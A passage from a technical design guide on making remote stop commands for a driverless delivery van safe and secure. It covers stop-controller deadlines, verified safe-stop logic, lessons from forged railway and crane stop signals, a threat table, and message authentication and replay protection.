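The van can combine the two approaches. A separate stop controller receives every authenticated command and passes it to the ADS as a request. It then checks whether the van is slowing down, and brakes directly if it isn't. The controller is a small computer with its own power supply, wheel-speed sensor and line to the brakes. The ADS cannot reprogram it or cancel its braking. If both call for braking, the van applies the harder of the two levels.

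The deadline is difficult to choose. Ten seconds would give a healthy ADS time to reach the parking bay in the table, but would let a compromised one drive another 139 m at 50 km/h. One second would limit the compromised ADS to 14 m, but would be too short to reach the bay and slightly too short to clear a level crossing.

Two stop commands with different deadlines solve most of the problem of choosing how the van stops. "Stop now" is for danger close to the van, and "stop when safe" is for everything else, such as a recall. The supervisor only has to know whether there is danger close to the van.

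1. After "stop now", the ADS has 0.2 seconds to start braking at 6.5 m/s². If it doesn't, the controller does.
2. If the controller's own map shows that the van would come to rest on a level crossing or in another forbidden place, the controller lets the van travel up to 20 m before braking has to begin.
3. After "stop when safe", the ADS must bring the van to rest within 150 m and 30 seconds, at whatever place it judges best.
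4. During those 150 m, the controller keeps calculating the highest speed from which the van could still stop in time, v = √(2 × 3.41 × d), where d is the distance left in metres. If the van is going faster than that, or the 30 seconds run out, the controller brakes at 3.41 m/s².

The allowance at a crossing is a distance because the van must travel 16 m to clear the tracks at any speed, counting its own length. This takes 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.9 seconds at 20 km/h, so a time limit that suits one speed would be wrong for the other.

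A healthy ADS that receives "stop when safe" drives on for five seconds, brakes for four and stops in the bay without the controller intervening. If the ADS has frozen while the motor is still driving the van, "stop now" stops the van in about 18 m, including 3 m before the controller acts. A compromised ADS can do the most harm after "stop when safe". It can hold 50 km/h for 122 m, until the permitted speed falls below the van's speed. The controller then stops the van at the 150 m mark, nearly 13 seconds after the command. Braking immediately at the same strength would have stopped it in 28 m. The extra distance is acceptable only when the stop isn't urgent, and a supervisor who sees that the van isn't slowing as expected can still send "stop now".

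This arrangement has three weaknesses. An attacker who can forge commands will pick "stop now", because it brakes hardest. An attacker who falsifies the van's position can make the controller act as if a crossing lies ahead, although this gains the attacker at most 20 m. A compromised ADS can still steer while the controller brakes.

Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) dealt with a similar steering problem in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. Their driverless vehicle protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders at up to 12 km/h, and a steering fault could send it into traffic. They limited the steering angle so that, after a fault, the vehicle would drift into the next lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. They gave this limit the strictest of the car industry's four safety integrity ratings, ASIL D, which let them lower the rating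 for staying within the shoulder markings from D to B.

A steering limit would help the van less. The van must be able to follow a bend of 100 m radius, and the same steering angle on a straight road would move it 4 m sideways during a 28 m stop. The limit would therefore have to depend on the road as well as the speed.

### Checking the logic that switches between manoeuvres

A layered stop depends on the software that decides when to change layers. Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, built such software for an electric research vehicle that drives itself from one car park to another. If satellite positioning fails, or a route planner finds no path, their supervisor activates a safe-stop planner. From a library of precomputed stopping paths, this planner selects those that suit the current speed, discards any that would hit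 an obstacle and picks the best remaining path based on where and when the vehicle would stop. If it finds none, the supervisor applies the emergency brake.

The team wrote seven requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is always or eventually true. One of them reads

□(SensorFailure → ◇(SafeStop ∨ EmergencyStop)),

which means that a sensor failure is always followed, sooner or later, by a safe stop or an emergency stop. A program called SPIN then searched a model of the vehicle's software for any sequence of events that broke a requirement. It found none, and all the checks together took about four minutes. The team also gave SPIN a statement that should be false, that the vehicle never reaches its destination. SPIN refuted it in 0.6 seconds, which confirmed that the model could complete a trip at all. A supervisor that never lets the vehicle arrive would be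 safe but useless.

The proof covers the switching logic, and it depends on several assumptions:

- the positioning software detects and reports its own failures;
- every planner answers a request with either success or failure;
- the vehicle stays within a bounded distance of its planned path;
- the emergency brake can always stop the vehicle.

The team also translated the design into SPIN's language by hand, which could have introduced errors. The model does not cover a planner that freezes without answering, or a compromised one that falsely reports success. "Eventually" in temporal logic sets no time limit, so a vehicle that stopped after ten kilometres would satisfy the requirement above. The van's controller addresses the last two gaps because it measures the van's speed and distance itself and does not wait for the ADS to report a failure.

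In simulation and on the real vehicle, the supervisor responded to a simulated positioning fault by stopping the vehicle beside the road. Krook and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may find no suitable path at the moment of failure, in which case the emergency brake would probably leave the vehicle in an active lane. They suggest storing manoeuvres in advance for such cases.

### Preparing the stop in advance

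A vehicle can plan its emergency stop while everything still works. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, applies this idea to an extreme case. Their system stops a car that has lost all its electronics, for example to lightning or an electromagnetic pulse.

A tank holds hydraulic fluid under pressure, and its valve stays closed as long as the electronics send a watchdog signal. When the signal stops, the valve opens and the pressure reaches the brakes through a second valve, which regulates how hard they grip. This second valve stays in its last position when the power fails. At least every 250 milliseconds during normal driving, a planning computer calculates the safest braking strength for an imminent failure and sets the second valve to it. After a failure, the car brakes at that strength until it stops, and the braking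 cannot be corrected because no computer or sensor is involved.

The first version had a flaw at level crossings. As the car approaches, the planner sets the valve for a stop before the tracks, and later for a stop beyond them. The valve takes about 50 milliseconds to move between the two settings, and a failure during that time could stop the car on the tracks. The team added a switch that bypasses the valve while it moves and applies a fixed braking force, such as full braking, instead.

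In 70 test stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the braking distance was predictable to within 6 m. That error is large compared with the 16 m stretch where the van would overlap a crossing, so the van would need a generous margin on both sides of the tracks. In 36 separate tests with the steering held straight, the car's sideways position after 90 m varied with a standard deviation of just under 1 m. Beyerer and colleagues tested the planning only in simulation and did not build the mechanical lock meant to hold the steering wheel in place. They do not estimate how much safety the system adds.

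The van's stop controller could borrow this idea by braking with a force that the ADS had chosen a fraction of a second earlier, taking into account the traffic behind the van, instead of always using one fixed force. The controller would have to reject very low values, since a compromised ADS could otherwise set the braking to almost nothing.

*Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023) describes a design that stores a whole path. During normal driving, the main automated driving system regularly plans an emergency path to a standstill and sends it to a separate system, the safe halt. If the main system's sensing or planning fails, the safe halt takes over and follows the last path it received. It uses its own sensors, including radar and ultrasound, to check the path for collisions and adjust the speed. This addresses the main hazard of a stored path,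 which is that someone may have stepped into it since it was planned. The design still depends on working steering and brakes.

Ackermann implemented the concept for a German research project, UNICARagil, and checked it against test cases. He found that it covers a large share of the possible combinations of faults and recommends validating it in public traffic. The design is less suited to handling deliberate attacks, because the path comes from the main ADS. An intruder who controlled the planner could supply a bad path before triggering the failure, and the independent sensors would detect the problem only if the path led into an obstacle.

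### Stopping when the position is false

Most of these manoeuvres depend on the vehicle knowing where it is. An attacker can make its position estimate wrong by transmitting false satellite signals. Automated vehicles usually combine satellite positions with lidar and motion sensors, but an attack called FusionRipper can still shift the combined estimate sideways by as much as 10 m. The vehicle then steers to compensate and drives off the road.

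Shen, Luo and colleagues, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, developed a defence called LD3. It compares two measurements of how far the vehicle is from the centre of its lane, one from the estimated position on the map and one from a camera that detects the lane markings. The difference at each step, r, feeds a running score:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |rᵢ| − b)

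The constant b keeps ordinary noise from accumulating in the score. If b were 0.6 m, a difference of 0.5 m would add nothing to the score, while a difference of 1 m would add 0.4 at every step. When the score passes a threshold, LD3 treats this as an attack and brakes at 4 m/s² until the vehicle stops. The vehicle stays in its lane rather than pulling over because it cannot locate the roadside from a false position. While braking, it steers by a blend of the two measurements, giving less weight to whichever has recently shown the larger deviation from the lane centre, in case the attacker is also spoofing the camera.

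In tests on 562 attack traces based on recordings of real drives, LD3 with suitable settings detected every attack and raised no false alarms. Four vehicles briefly crossed a lane line, but all of them came to rest inside the lane. Braking while still relying on the false position worked much worse. In one group of motorway traces, more than three-quarters of the vehicles still drifted far enough to leave the road, even though LD3 had detected the attack. In a car park test at 2 and 4 m/s, LD3 stopped a small research vehicle within 10 cm of the lane centre.

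These results are good evidence that an in-lane stop can work even when the vehicle's position estimate is false. They are weaker evidence about false stops, because 562 traces are too few to show how often a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day would stop for no reason. LD3 needs visible lane markings, and an attacker who falsified the camera input and the position estimate at the same time could in theory defeat it. Shen and colleagues also expect following drivers to keep a safe distance, but many drivers don't.

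### Driving remotely only where the vehicle can stop alone

The most awkward case is a vehicle that a remote operator is driving over the network because its ADS cannot handle the situation. Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to take it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer stop the vehicle. The ADS may not be able to stop it safely either, because it was not designed for construction sites. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another car runs into it.

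Several groups have worked on an older approach, the *free corridor*, in which a remotely driven vehicle must always have enough clear road ahead to stop if the link fails. If a van takes half a second to detect the failure and then brakes at 3.41 m/s², the corridor must be 35 m long at 50 km/h but only 2.5 m at 10 km/h. With 20 m clear, the van may drive at no more than 36 km/h. The corridor doesn't protect the driver behind, and a worker can step into it after the link has failed.

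Brettin and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would let a remote operator drive or assist a vehicle only in conditions where a purpose-built onboard system can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link. They call these conditions the *teleoperation ODD*. A lost connection would then end the trip without making the vehicle unsafe, and the manufacturer would no longer have to prove that a mobile network is reliable. One of the four researchers works for Vay, a remote-driving company whose business the rule would restrict.

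One objection to the rule is that it requires the onboard autonomy that remote driving was meant to replace. The researchers concede that their onboard system would be Level 4 in SAE's classification, which means it handles its own failures without a human to fall back on. A manufacturer that could build such a system for construction sites might not need the remote operator.

On the construction site, this objection is only partly right. The onboard system would only have to stop without hitting anyone, which is a smaller task than interpreting a worker's hand signals or deciding which of two sets of lane markings applies. But on sites where traffic in both directions takes turns on a single lane, a stopped van blocks everyone, including ambulances. The van would have to either drive out by itself, which requires the full driving task, or avoid the site altogether.

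The rule is easier to meet at low speed. The researchers reject plain braking as a fallback because of their simulations of rear-end collisions, which covered a road with a 50 km/h limit. At 10 km/h the van stops in about a metre. At that speed on a closed-off site, an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre might require only short-range sensors and a clear corridor. The same equipment would not be adequate on a motorway site where lorries pass at 80 km/h. The rule therefore permits remote driving in some situations that the ADS could not handle alone, though in far fewer than all the situations where it gets stuck. The researchers also allow for exceptions in emergencies, such as getting a passenger out of immediate danger.

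The same limit applies to the two stop commands, because "stop when safe" relies on the ADS to judge where a stop is safe, and the ADS cannot do that on a construction site outside its ODD. While an operator is driving the van there, the stop controller should pass the command to the dedicated onboard system if the van has one, and otherwise brake at once, rather than give the ADS 150 m to find a place to stop.

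## Listing how a stop command can be forged, blocked or replayed

The two stop commands help only if the van receives the ones its supervisor sends and obeys no others. To find out how that could go wrong, the designer follows a command from the supervisor's account through the control server, the network, the vehicle gateway and the in-vehicle bus (the wiring over which the van's computers exchange messages) to the brake controller. At each point, the designer asks who could cause a false stop, a missed stop, a false release or a withheld release, what access that person would need, and how much the attack would cost.

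That makes 24 questions, and each needs a specific answer. "Someone with a supervisor's stolen password sends 'stop now' as the van approaches a level crossing" is more useful than "Hackers could attack the server" because the designer can then ask how passwords get stolen and whether the stop controller would keep the van off the tracks.

The resources an attacker needs are the hardest part to estimate, but past attacks on trains and experiments on cranes and a surgical robot give some idea of them.

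### The Polish radio-stop signal

Polish trains carry an analogue radio with an alarm function called radio-stop. A certain sequence of tones, which doesn't identify the sender, makes every train in range on the same channel brake.

On the evening of Friday 25 August 2023, someone used radio stop signals to halt 20 passenger and freight trains in north-western Poland, and another train stopped the next day, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. Between the signals, the sender played the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin. Gizmodo's *Poland’s Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack* reports that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik put the cost of the equipment at $30. Services resumed within hours. On Saturday, the traffic controller let the driver continue after the train's staff confirmed that there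 was no danger.

The recordings made Russia an obvious suspect, but forged stops were already routine in Poland. The country's audit office, NIK, published the figures in *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report on railway crisis management. The last column below is the delay divided by the number of signals.

| Period | Unauthorised signals | Total train delay | Delay per signal |
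|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 488 | 495 min | 1.0 min |
| 2021 | 440 | 1,785 min | 4.1 min |
| 2022 | 482 | 560 min | 1.2 min |
| January to September 2023 | 561 | 1,494 min | 2.7 min |

This works out to about three forged signals every two days, with an average delay of just over two minutes. Many of the signals probably stopped no train. The head of PKP PLK, the company that manages the network, told Radio Kraków that when a train does stop, the dispatcher and driver talk immediately, and the train moves on within minutes if the alarm did not come from the area. The head of the company also said that the signals did not affect safety.

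Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) reports in *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* that it arrested a 57-year-old man who had repeatedly used the radio-stop system to stop trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, starting in March 2024. The agency says he risked causing a large-scale disaster.

Forged stops could do more harm on a road than the short delays suggest. Railway signalling normally keeps the next train out of the stretch of track that a stopped train occupies, but nothing comparable protects the van from a car 15 m behind it.

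Some Polish security specialists objected to calling the 2023 incidents a cyberattack. One of them, Andrzej Bartosiewicz, pointed out that a security monitoring centre cannot detect radio-stop signals because they never pass through a computer network. A fleet operator has the same problem if someone transmits a forged command directly to the van, because the operator's server will have no record of it. If the van also keeps a log, investigators can compare it with the server's records. A command that appears only in the van's log must have entered somewhere after the server.

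Replacing the signal is slow. In January 2025, the infrastructure ministry told parliament that PKP PLK could switch off radio-stop completely only once digital radio was running (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The digital radio project covers about 13,800 km of line, and the ministry could not give a completion date because PKP PLK was in mediation with the contractor. Meanwhile, PKP PLK was replacing old radio sets and planned to study a version of the signal that would be harder to imitate.

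PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) reports that the first digital sections entered full service in December 2025 and that the total was due to reach about 1,500 km in March 2026. Testing on the Central Railway Line, another major route, was scheduled for August 2026 (Developing Telecoms). PKP PLK expects the digital system to reduce unauthorised alarms considerably, but RailMarket's *Study warns of ERTMS cyber risks* reports that a June 2026 study from Munich lists that system among the main cyber risks in European train control.

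### A checksum in place of a key

On North American freight trains, a device on the last wagon reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes at the rear on command. The messages between them carry a checksum but no authentication. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about this link in July 2025 (CVE-2025-1727). The latest version of the warning is *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025).

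A checksum lets the receiver detect messages garbled by noise. Unlike a message authentication code, it uses no secret key, so an attacker can compute the correct checksum for a forged message. A test engineer who corrupts messages at random will see the receiver reject nearly all of them and may wrongly conclude that the link is protected against forgery.

According to CISA, an attacker within radio range could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The agency rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 under one version of the usual severity scale and 7.2 under a newer one, and knows of no attack that has used it. CISA does not explain how the brakes would fail, beyond saying that forged commands could overwhelm them. The possibility matters for the van too, because its stop controller relies on brakes with their own store of pressure or power. A designer should check how many forged stops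 in quick succession would drain that store, because the van might then fail to stop on the next genuine command.

The railway industry had known about the problem for years. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports the account of Neil Smith, one of the two researchers whom CISA credits. Smith found the flaw in 2012 and later learned that someone had reported it to the Association of American Railroads (AAR) in 2005. The AAR wanted proof from a real train rather than a laboratory, which was hard to provide safely. In 2018 the second researcher, Eric Reuter, found the flaw independently and presented technical details at a hacker conference. Smith submitted his findings again in 2024, and the AAR eventually announced that it would act.

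Smith and CISA disagree about how hard the attack is. Smith says that an attacker could do it from a long way off with hardware costing less than $500, and could shut down the whole national railway. Chris Butera of CISA says that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, which makes widespread attacks less feasible. Both can be partly right. An attacker with cheap hardware still needs to understand the protocol, but it becomes easier to learn once someone has presented it at a conference. One transmitter is enough to stop a single train, but an attacker would need many, in many places, to shut down a national network.

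About 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the rear of trains are due to be replaced, and SecurityWeek reported that the work should begin in 2026. *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*, published by Particle News, gives 2027 as the target for the new protocol, but it is a news aggregator's summary and weak evidence for a date. CISA's September 2025 revision still described the AAR as "pursuing" new equipment, and Siemens, which makes some of the devices, says it plans no software fix for existing ones. Trains with those devices will keep accepting forged commands until the hardware is replaced.

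A cryptographic key does not reliably prevent forged stop commands if nobody changes it. On 5 April 2026 a student in Taiwan sent a false general alarm over the high-speed railway's internal radio system. Four trains switched to manual braking, and the disruption lasted 48 minutes, according to The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains*. The railway had not changed its cryptographic keys for 19 years. A friend had reportedly given the student some of the system's settings (heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system*).

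The trains had human drivers, but they still stopped because procedure required them to brake when the alarm came. Officials first suspected an employee. Staff counted their radios, found none missing and called the police. Identifying the student took two weeks of work with radio logs and camera footage (CPO Magazine). A fleet operator whose van receives a forged command with a valid tag should expect the same confusion, because the evidence will suggest that its own staff sent the command.

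### Cranes and a surgical robot

Many cranes and hoists have a handheld radio control with an emergency-stop button. Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, examined such controls and described five kinds of attack:

- replaying a recorded command;
- injecting a forged command;
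- abusing the emergency stop;
- pairing the machine with a controller that does not belong to its operator;
- reprogramming the controller, possibly through the computer that configures it.

Computer Weekly reported that products from seven of the largest manufacturers were vulnerable and that recorded messages stayed valid indefinitely. Trend Micro also demonstrated that an attacker can abuse the emergency stop to keep a machine permanently out of action. Of the four errors, this is first a false stop and then a withheld release, because the attacker stops the machine again at every attempt to restart it.

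The pairing attack has an equivalent for the van. If an intruder can register a new operator station with the control server, the server will attach valid proofs of origin to the intruder's commands, and the van will accept them.

An attacker may be able to trigger an emergency stop without forging a stop command. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) showed this at the University of Washington with the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. The robot's software halts the whole machine if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. The team connected another computer to the network and sent a single movement command that broke these limits, which stopped the robot. By repeating the command, the team could keep anyone from resetting it.

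The Raven accepted correctly formed commands from any sender, which the team considered almost certainly an oversight and easy to fix. Authentication would have blocked this command, but it would not prevent someone at the roadside from triggering the van's own protective stop, for example by placing a dummy in the road or overloading the lidar. In those cases the van brakes correctly, because its sensors detect an obstacle or return no usable data.

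Drones should get the same checks. If a drone's radio link accepts any correctly formed command without checking the sender, someone nearby with a suitable transmitter could order it to land or switch off its motors. An attacker needs about the same access as for a Polish train, but a drone will fall if its motors stop in flight.

### The manufacturer's access

The van's manufacturer can also reach the vehicle, usually to update its software. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could update its bus over the mobile network and had access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The other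 bus, from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, could not receive updates this way. Ruter's experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused this access (ScandAsia), and the buses have human drivers. The result is still relevant to the van because such access can stop a vehicle even if no part of it is labelled "stop". Someone who can switch off the power supply remotely has a stop category 0 command, which a designer will miss by listing only messages that contain the word "stop".

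Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes a more troubling case, in which a maintenance company serviced trains that then would not run, although they were in working order. The company hired hackers, who found signs in the software that the manufacturer might have programmed the trains to fail under certain conditions, such as standing for more than ten days at the workshops of competing repair companies. Zubrzycka-Wasil presents this as a suspicion, and the audit office where she works did not investigate it. The suspicion is enough to justify including manufacturers in the threat list, because a manufacturer has legitimate access, knows the system better than any intruder and may have a commercial reason to keep a vehicle stopped.

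### Why stopping is easier to forge than driving

These cases all involve weak authentication, and in each the attacker needs only one message and no view of the vehicle to force a stop. An emergency stop has to work after a single action and override everything else, so the receiver obeys at once, without further checks. Driving the vehicle into a wall is harder, because the attacker has to send a continuous series of steering and speed commands that suit a road they can see only through a delayed camera picture, while the vehicle's collision avoidance counteracts those commands.

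The surgical robot experiments support this, with a qualification. When the team altered the operator's commands in transit, even reversing the arms completely, the five participants adapted within about a second and a half and finished the task. A single unacceptable movement command, however, stopped the robot. Yet the team also took full control of the Raven with the same access that they used to stop it. On an unprotected link, gaining access may be equally easy whether the attacker wants to stop the robot or control it, but controlling it takes more skill after that.

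Designers have also tended to leave stop functions unprotected because they regard a stopped machine as safe. Yaniv Mallet of the rail security company Cylus said of older railway systems that "train stoppage was not seen as a concern".

### The list for the van

Published threat lists help designers find threats missing from their own lists. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) lists 42 threats to automated vehicles, including attacks on the modem, the in-vehicle bus, the brakes and the cloud, and dishonest factory staff. It rates each threat on five criteria, such as damage and ease of attack, and combines the ratings into one score.

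The scores are less useful than the list of attacks. They are the researchers' own judgements, and some do not match the ratings beside them. One modem attack scores 2.6, although its five ratings average 3.2. Flooding a vehicle's internal bus and breaking into the cloud both score 3.8 and have the same rating for the number of people affected, but in a fleet the first may stop one van and the second a thousand.

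The table for the van therefore rates the difficulty of each attack separately from its reach. "Low" means less than about $1,000 and easily found knowledge, "medium" means weeks of skilled work or help from an insider, and "high" means months of specialist work. These ratings are estimates informed by the cases above. The table assumes the van does not yet check who sent a command, so the designer can see what each protection must achieve. The last row covers the roadside, which is not on the command path but can produce the same errors.

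| Point and access | False stop | Missed stop | False release | Withheld release | Cost and reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator's account:** stolen password or dishonest supervisor | Sends a real stop command | Ignores an alert or stops the wrong van | Releases a van after a collision | Refuses to release it or locks colleagues out | Low to medium; every van the account can command |
| **Control server:** intruder, administrator or supplier | Orders stops that look genuine | Discards the command and shows a false confirmation | Orders releases that look genuine | Discards releases | High; up to 1,000 vans |
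| **Network:** anyone with a transmitter near the van | Forges or replays a stop | Jams the link | Forges or replays a release | Jams the link or keeps repeating the stop | Low to medium; vans within range |
| **Vehicle gateway:** intruder using a software flaw, or the manufacturer through an update | Passes on an invented stop | Discards a genuine stop | Passes on an invented release | Discards a genuine release | High for the first van, then low for others with the same flaw |
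| **In-vehicle bus:** someone who has fitted a device in the workshop | Imitates the gateway | Floods the bus | Imitates the gateway | Floods the bus or repeats the stop | Medium; one van |
| **Brake controller:** someone who can alter its software or parts | Applies the brakes | Reports braking but applies no pressure | Lets go of the brakes | Keeps the brakes on | High; one van, or all if the manufacturer's software is altered |
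| **Roadside:** anyone who can reach the van's sensors | Fakes an obstacle | Hides a danger, so that no alert reaches the supervisor | Hides a person from a van that checks before moving | Keeps the obstacle in view | Low; one van |

Adding a message authentication code and a running number to each command would prevent most of the forging and replaying in the network row, provided that the keys stay secret, but it would not prevent jamming. To forge stops, an attacker would then have to compromise the supervisor's account or the control server. That usually takes more effort than buying a transmitter, so attacks would be rarer, but a successful one could reach far more vans. The designer should therefore re-estimate the whole table after adding each protection.

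The table also treats every entry as a separate attack, but an attacker can combine them. Someone might put a dummy in front of the van at the exit of a fire station, remove it once the van has stopped, and jam the link so the supervisor cannot tell the van to move. If the van waits for the supervisor's permission before driving on, it will block the fire engine. Each step costs little, and none requires breaking any cryptography.

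## Deciding who may order a stop and what proof to demand

Without authentication, anyone with a suitable transmitter could stop a vehicle. A message authentication code keeps out most forged stop commands, but it can also cause the vehicle to reject genuine ones. Suppose a supervisor sees on camera that a cyclist has fallen under a van as it pulls away, and presses "stop now". The command arrives in half a second, but the van's clock has drifted by a minute, so the gateway discards the command as out of date. An expired certificate or a half-finished key change could have the same result.

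Asking the supervisor for a password when they press the stop button would break ISO's single-action rule. Instead, the supervisor logs in at the start of the shift, and the server automatically attaches the proof to each command. The designer decides in advance what counts as proof and what the van does when the proof is missing or wrong.

### Three positions

One option is for the van to obey every correctly formed stop message, whoever sent it, just as a factory's emergency-stop button works for anyone who presses it. There would be no key to expire, and a fire officer from another county could stop the van without first registering with its operator. The Polish railways have used this arrangement for years, and each forged signal causes a delay of about two minutes. If a false stop is that brief, checking the sender doesn't seem worth the risk of missing a stop that could save a life.

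The opposite position is that the van should obey only authenticated commands. A false stop on a road can cause a collision, and a forger can time it for when a collision is most likely. The operator can find faulty keys and clocks by testing, but can't control how many people want to forge commands. If the van misses a remote stop, it still has some protection because its own sensors can trigger a stop without a key. The main weakness is that key failures can affect many vans at once. If the same certificate expires at midnight in all 1,000 vans, the operator may not find out until it tries to recall the fleet.

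The compromise is to demand little proof for a stop and much more for a release. A mistaken release is more dangerous because the van may run someone over, whereas an operator can restart a van that was stopped by mistake. But strict release requirements make forged stops more useful to an attacker. If a technician needs 40 minutes to reach and release the van, 15 forged messages are enough to keep it stationary for a ten-hour working day.

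IEC 62443-3-3, a security standard for industrial control systems, seems at first to support lenient checks. It requires that access controls not prevent essential functions, including safety functions, from operating. Authentication must not keep a safety function from starting, and a system must not lock an account needed for an essential function, even temporarily.

The rule allows a remote stop to require authentication, as long as a fault in the checking doesn't leave the van with no way to stop. For the van, this means that a protective stop triggered by the radar must never wait for a key, and that five mistyped passwords must not lock a supervisor out of the stop button. A gateway that has just rejected a thousand bad messages must still check the next one. The standard was written for industrial plants, so the rule is a principle to borrow, like those in the machinery standards.

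### The railway's unprotected emergency stop

European railways have tried the compromise. Under the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), a control centre radios trains permission to move. The EuroRadio protocol adds a 64-bit message authentication code to these messages. Its specification comes from UNISIG, a group of signalling manufacturers.

Version 3.2.0 of UNISIG's *EuroRadio FIS* contains an exception: "High priority data are sent without MAC protection." These messages can hold at most 25 bytes, and the protocol doesn't guarantee their delivery. The control centre can send them only after it and the train have authenticated each other and opened a connection.

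*An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication* (Chothia, Ordean and colleagues, 2017) reports that only two commands can skip the normal authentication check, and both are emergency stops. The message that revokes an emergency stop must pass the check, so ERTMS requires less proof to stop a train than to release it.

Speed is one likely reason for the exception, since an unprotected message skips most of the checks on its way to the train's control software. Another may be the belief that a false stop does little harm. Elsewhere in the specification, UNISIG explains that a request to close a connection needs no special protection because closing it "impacts only on availability". A train that stops unnecessarily is usually still safe, though late.

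de Ruiter, Thomas and Chothia (2016), in *A Formal Security Analysis of ERTMS Train to Trackside Protocols*, tested what an attacker could do with the exception. They described the protocol to ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks. The imagined attacker could read, block, alter and insert messages but could not break the cryptography. With ordinary messages, the attacker could not insert, replay or reorder anything. With emergency messages, all three attacks worked. The keys stayed secret, so the attacker still couldn't impersonate the control centre when a connection opened, but could slip a stop command into a connection that was already open.

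The team concluded that forged stops might not directly lead to collisions but could cause serious disruption, with crews and trains left in the wrong places. The disruption would be worse if a train stopped where it had no radio reception, because the control centre could not cancel the stop. They recommended adding a MAC to emergency messages, which the receiver could still check before any others. If the keys became corrupted, staff could fall back on voice radio. They did not think the problem needed an immediate fix and noted that inserting data into a railway radio connection may be difficult.

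The current specification, UNISIG's *EuroRadio FIS* (2023), no longer includes the high-priority service, which was the best-known precedent for an emergency stop without proof. Every data message now carries a MAC. Security may not have been the only reason for the change, since the old service never worked over packet-switched connections, the type that modern data networks use.

The original reasoning applies poorly to roads because no signalling system keeps the car behind the van at a safe distance. A train also usually has a driver who can talk to the dispatcher and move on after a false alarm, whereas nobody in the van can answer a voice call. A forged stop can therefore do more harm to the van than to a train, and the van has fewer fallbacks if its cryptographic keys fail.

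### What goes into the proof

The van's gateway needs to know that a command is authentic, meant for this van, new and still current. The server can cover all of this with one tag:

tag = MAC(key, van 417 | stop now | no. 58,213 | valid until 14:03:17)

The vertical bars mean that the server joins the four fields together before computing the tag.

Including the vehicle's identity in the calculation prevents an attacker from redirecting a command to another van that holds the same key. EuroRadio similarly includes the receiver's identity. It also includes a marker for the message's direction, so that an attacker can't send a message back to the device that created it.

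The running number blocks replays. The gateway stores the last number it accepted and rejects any command whose number isn't higher. If a number is skipped, the gateway should accept the higher one and report the gap, which shows the operator that a command went missing. If it required the very next number, losing command 58,213 would make it reject 58,214 and every later command. De Ruiter and colleagues recommended such a counter for trains because the timestamps in train-control messages only have to increase and therefore don't reveal a deleted message.

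A running number doesn't protect against a genuine command that an attacker has held back. Suppose the supervisor sends "stop now" while the van is in a side street. The attacker records the message and jams the link so that the van never receives it. Ten minutes later, with a lorry close behind the van, the attacker transmits the recording. Its tag is valid and its number is higher than any the van has accepted, so the van can reject it only by checking the expiry time. If commands expire after ten seconds, a van moving at 50 km/h travels 139 m before the recording becomes useless.

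The server can use a digital signature instead of a MAC. It signs each command with a private key that only it holds, and the van checks the signature with a public key that can't create new ones. A thief who takes a van apart finds nothing that helps forge commands. With a MAC, the thief would find a working key, so each van needs its own key. Signatures are longer than MACs and usually depend on certificates, which expire.

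The van's separate stop controller should check the tag itself rather than rely on the gateway. If the gateway verifies the tag and then passes a bare "stop" to the brakes, anyone with access to the in-vehicle bus can send the same message. Berdich and Groza analyse this kind of access for an automatic emergency braking system in *Secure by Design Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Accordance with ISO 21434*. Their attackers replay recorded bus messages, inject random values or block messages altogether, and more careful ones alter values too slightly for an intrusion detector to catch. If the stop controller checks the tag, an attacker who manipulates the gateway or bus can still block a command but cannot forge one.

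### Keeping the keys and clocks working

The case against strict authentication depends mostly on how often it rejects genuine commands. The operator can reduce that rate only by finding faults before an emergency. In the illustrative fleet, each van needs one genuine remote stop per 10,000 hours of driving, so at ten hours a day, a broken key could go unnoticed for almost three years.

Regular tests would reveal a fault in a van's handling of stop commands much sooner than waiting for a real stop. Once an hour, the server can send each van an authenticated "test" command, which the stop controller checks in the same way as a real stop and confirms without braking. The test also exercises the counter and the clock.

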